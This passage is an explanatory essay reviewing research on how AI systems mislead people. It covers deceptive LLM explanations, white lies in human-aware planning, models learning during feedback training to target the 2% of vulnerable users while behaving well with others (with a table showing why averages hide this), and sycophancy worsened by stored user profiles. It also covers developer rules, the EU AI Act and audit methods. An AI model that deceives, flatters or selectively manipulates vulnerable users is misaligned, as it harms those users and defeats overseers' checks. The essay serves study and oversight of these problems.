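An AI system can mislead people with an explanation even without a model of their errors. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), 589 people each rated how likely 20 news headlines were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their ratings. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had produced by having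 GPT-3, an older model, complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because".

A wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. People who did better on trick questions that test reflection weren't detectably better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it.

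Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and the difference may have little to do with the quality of the explanations, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers also selected the explanations for relevance and style, so a typical GPT-3 explanation might have been less convincing.

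People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation's verdict didn't follow from its reasons than when it did. For true headlines, the researchers found no significant difference. Readers may therefore notice some gaps in an argument, but this wouldn't protect them from a logical argument with a false premise.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) instructed language models to defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of. The expected answer was "control", but ChatGPT defended "trouble" by saying that governments face many problems that slow them down. Paid raters scored how convincing each wrong answer was, from 1 to 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average score from 2.96 to 3.53, Claude's from 3.66 to 3.72 and ChatGPT's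 from 3.74 to 3.84.

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. Before any explanation, average ratings ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, apparently for the same wrong answers, so the differences between groups of raters were bigger than any of the effects. The researchers had also chosen wrong answers that were nearly as good as the right ones.

A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, checked the explanations for persuasive techniques. It found that over 90% of the explanations for a separate set of logic problems reframed the question, and that most explanations of the commonsense answers presented facts or evidence selectively. These techniques are close to leaving out the paint, although the models had instructions to argue strongly and not to admit that other answers were possible.

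In both studies, the researchers made the models defend wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that supported the AI's actual predictions, some of which were wrong. In this preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

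The explanations didn't detectably change how often people were right, but people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggested that this didn't help because people who saw explanations also followed the AI more when it was wrong. In some conditions, this increase was at least as large as the increase when the AI was right.

Marusich and colleagues expected people to follow the AI more as the style became more persuasive, but the extremely persuasive explanations seemed less effective than the neutral ones. A ban on pushy language would have missed the explanations that increased reliance most. None of the explanations was tailored to its reader, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user model would make the problem worse.

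### Useful lies

A system that knows what someone believes can also work out which falsehood would satisfy her. Model reconciliation normally prevents the system from telling her that falsehood by allowing only true corrections. If a designer drops that rule, the shortest explanation may be false.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives an example from a rescue operation. A rescuer takes a roundabout route through a damaged building, and a teammate with an old map asks why. The true explanation has to mention rubble in several places, because mentioning only one would still leave the route looking odd. The rescuer could instead say, falsely, that a door on the left is blocked. This explains the route in one short message, which is useful when communication is limited.

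The lie is meant to help, and it may work well until somebody needs to use the door. The teammate might send a second rescuer the long way round, or give up on someone behind the door. A program that counts only the length of this explanation won't account for these harms.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked participants in a thought experiment whether such a lie was acceptable if it improved the team's performance, and then whether it would still be acceptable if the teammate was likely to find out. The second question resembles the test of whether the juror would accept a method once she knew about it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare the problem to the doctor-patient relationship.

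In a rescue, the teammates at least share a goal. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. The user may want to eat better, but she may also want to decide for herself what to eat. Computer scientist Kambhampati told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) that once he has a mental model of someone, he can manipulate that person. He also jokes that he was ecstatic when his child first managed to lie, presumably because lying takes some understanding of what other people believe.

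Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a minimal explanation, even if true, could be called a lie by omission, because it may depend on the listener's other false beliefs. For example, the operator of the robot Fetch accepts its plan after one correction partly because she doesn't know that the robot has to crouch. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the same could be said of reasons that a system makes up after the fact, such as the Bayes calculation it gives to support an answer it recalled from memory. They themselves use "lie" only for information that the system knows to be false.

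Leaving something out can't be wrong in itself, because every explanation does it. A reasonable test is whether the missing fact would change what the listener concludes or does. The paint would change the juror's reasons, and the need to crouch would change how the operator uses the robot. The robot's colour wouldn't matter to either of them.

### Exploitation that nobody intended

NAG's designers gave it an explicit parameter for how far to exploit people's errors, but a language model can learn to exploit people without one. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. If the reward is a user's thumbs-up, the model can get it by helping her or by changing her mood or beliefs so that she approves.

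Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

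A hypothetical example shows why this happens and why it is hard to detect. Suppose 70% of users give an honest reply a thumbs-up, while a manipulative reply gets a thumbs-up from 95% of vulnerable users but only 40% of the rest.

| Policy | Approval if 2% of users are vulnerable |
| --- | --- |
| Honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 41.1% |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 70.5% |

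Manipulating everyone would be a failure, so training discourages it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users gains half a percentage point, which is enough for training to reward it but too little for a developer to notice in the average. The model needs some kind of user model to tell vulnerable users from the rest, so in this setting, getting better at modelling users makes the harmful policy possible.

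Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and having another language model filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, we can't tell from the experiments how often this happens in practice, but they show that a system can learn to exploit people without anyone intending it.

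### Sycophancy and stored profiles

A milder version of this happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. It had also seen that, in some cases, the model's memory of a user made the problem worse, but it had no evidence that this was true in general.

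For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without this material. Models were generally more likely to agree with the user when they had it, and the largest increases came from condensed profiles like those that chatbots store. With such a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured agreement rose by 45%.

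Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the conversations in its context were synthetic and not from the user, so a long context alone may make some models less critical. A more accurate user model did increase another form of sycophancy. Models moved their answers towards a user's viewpoint only when they could infer that viewpoint accurately.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 language models on cases where a user's stored memories could lead the model to reinforce the user's biases. The median failure rate was 97%. The benchmark's designers wrote these cases to expose the problem, so models presumably fail much less often in ordinary conversations. But the result suggests that models have trouble identifying when to ignore stored memories.

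Sycophancy doesn't fit every definition of manipulation. If a system records that the juror dislikes correction and then tells her that 80% is right, it misrepresents the evidence and gives in to one of her weaknesses, but it doesn't push her toward a belief she didn't already want to hold. She is still left with a false answer, and she has less reason to be suspicious than if the system had tried to change her mind.

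### What developers' rules and the law require

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may tell a smoker about a frightening risk if the risk is real and bears on her decision, but it may not exploit her biases or psychological weaknesses.

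Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, or would expect her to be upset if she found out. This applies the disclosure test to the method of influence. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would cover leaving out the paint. It rules out white lies too, so Claude couldn't tell the teammate that the door was blocked. It also warns against being condescending about people's ability to handle information and make their own decisions.

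OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, are similar. A model must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. By default, it also shouldn't withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding, which OpenAI classes as lying by omission. Models should avoid sycophancy and condescending corrections, and they should not encourage emotional attachments that undermine people's interest in other people.

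Neither company's rules forbid modelling people's errors. Both would allow a system to show the juror the counts because it expects her to overlook the base rate. The rules against condescension also make it harder to justify leaving out the paint on the grounds that she wouldn't understand it.

The EU's AI Act is much narrower. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

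Leaving out the paint would probably be legal under this article, since a true conclusion is unlikely to cause significant harm. Mentioning only the witness to get an innocent driver convicted could be illegal. The companies' rules concern process harm, while the law applies only if there is also a serious outcome harm.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. A system that targeted people desperate for money with ruinous loans might fall under it. Overlooking base rates wouldn't count as such a vulnerability, because people of every age and income do it. An error model is therefore more likely to raise questions under Article 5(1)(a).

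It isn't obvious how "purposefully" applies to a system that learned to manipulate from user feedback. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written about a draft of the law, proposed judging manipulation by incentives, intent and covertness. It treated behaviour as intentional if it systematically produces some outcome, rather than by chance. The models that singled out vulnerable users would meet that standard. The paper also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, which can sometimes give the wrong result.

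The Act's preamble states that the provider needn't have intended the harm. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission also interprets the ban as covering systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended them to. Companies have reason to take this interpretation seriously because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

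### Checking the rules from outside

All of these rules are hard to enforce because an outsider sees only the explanation. The same message, mentioning only the witness, is honest if the system knows nothing else and misleading if it knows about the paint. Tailoring makes the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that courts often ask how a reasonable person would react to an advert, which makes little sense if a company aimed it at one person at one moment. The company may not even be able to recover what each person saw.

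One reply is that outsiders can compare many conversations instead of judging one. Auditors could give a system the same case file, including the paint, and have simulated jurors with different weaknesses ask about it. If the system mentions the paint only to jurors who understand base rates, it is probably exploiting the others. This would have a good chance of catching the behaviour Williams and Carroll found if the auditors included the right kind of vulnerable user. With only 2% of users vulnerable, a random sample of 100 would include none about 13% of the time, and an auditor might easily overlook one or two.

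Auditors can also measure how much people's beliefs change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues, in which AI agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The paper uses such changes to test an interface that shows users which manipulative tactics a system is using. But belief change alone doesn't reveal manipulation, because accurate information can change beliefs more than most manipulation does. For example, a juror who sees the counts may move from 80% to 41%.

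El-Sayed and colleagues favour checking the process directly. Testers can try to provoke specific techniques, such as fearmongering, and developers can train classifiers to recognise them. This avoids arguments about which outcomes are harmful, though they acknowledge that people can get round classifiers that learned from few or no examples. A classifier that reads only the text can't detect that a fact has been left out. Probes like those behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard might one day show that a system had inferred a user's weakness before it wrote its response.

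The most practical approach may be to check how a company trains its system. An auditor can't easily tell whether one reply exploited the juror, but can find out whether the company rewards replies that she approves of and whether those rewards depend on what she believes afterwards. Carroll and colleagues expect that much of the manipulation AI systems learn will come from incentives like these, and that changing the incentives could prevent it. The audit would still need the company's cooperation, and Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let researchers study deployed systems in this way, since the findings could damage their reputations.
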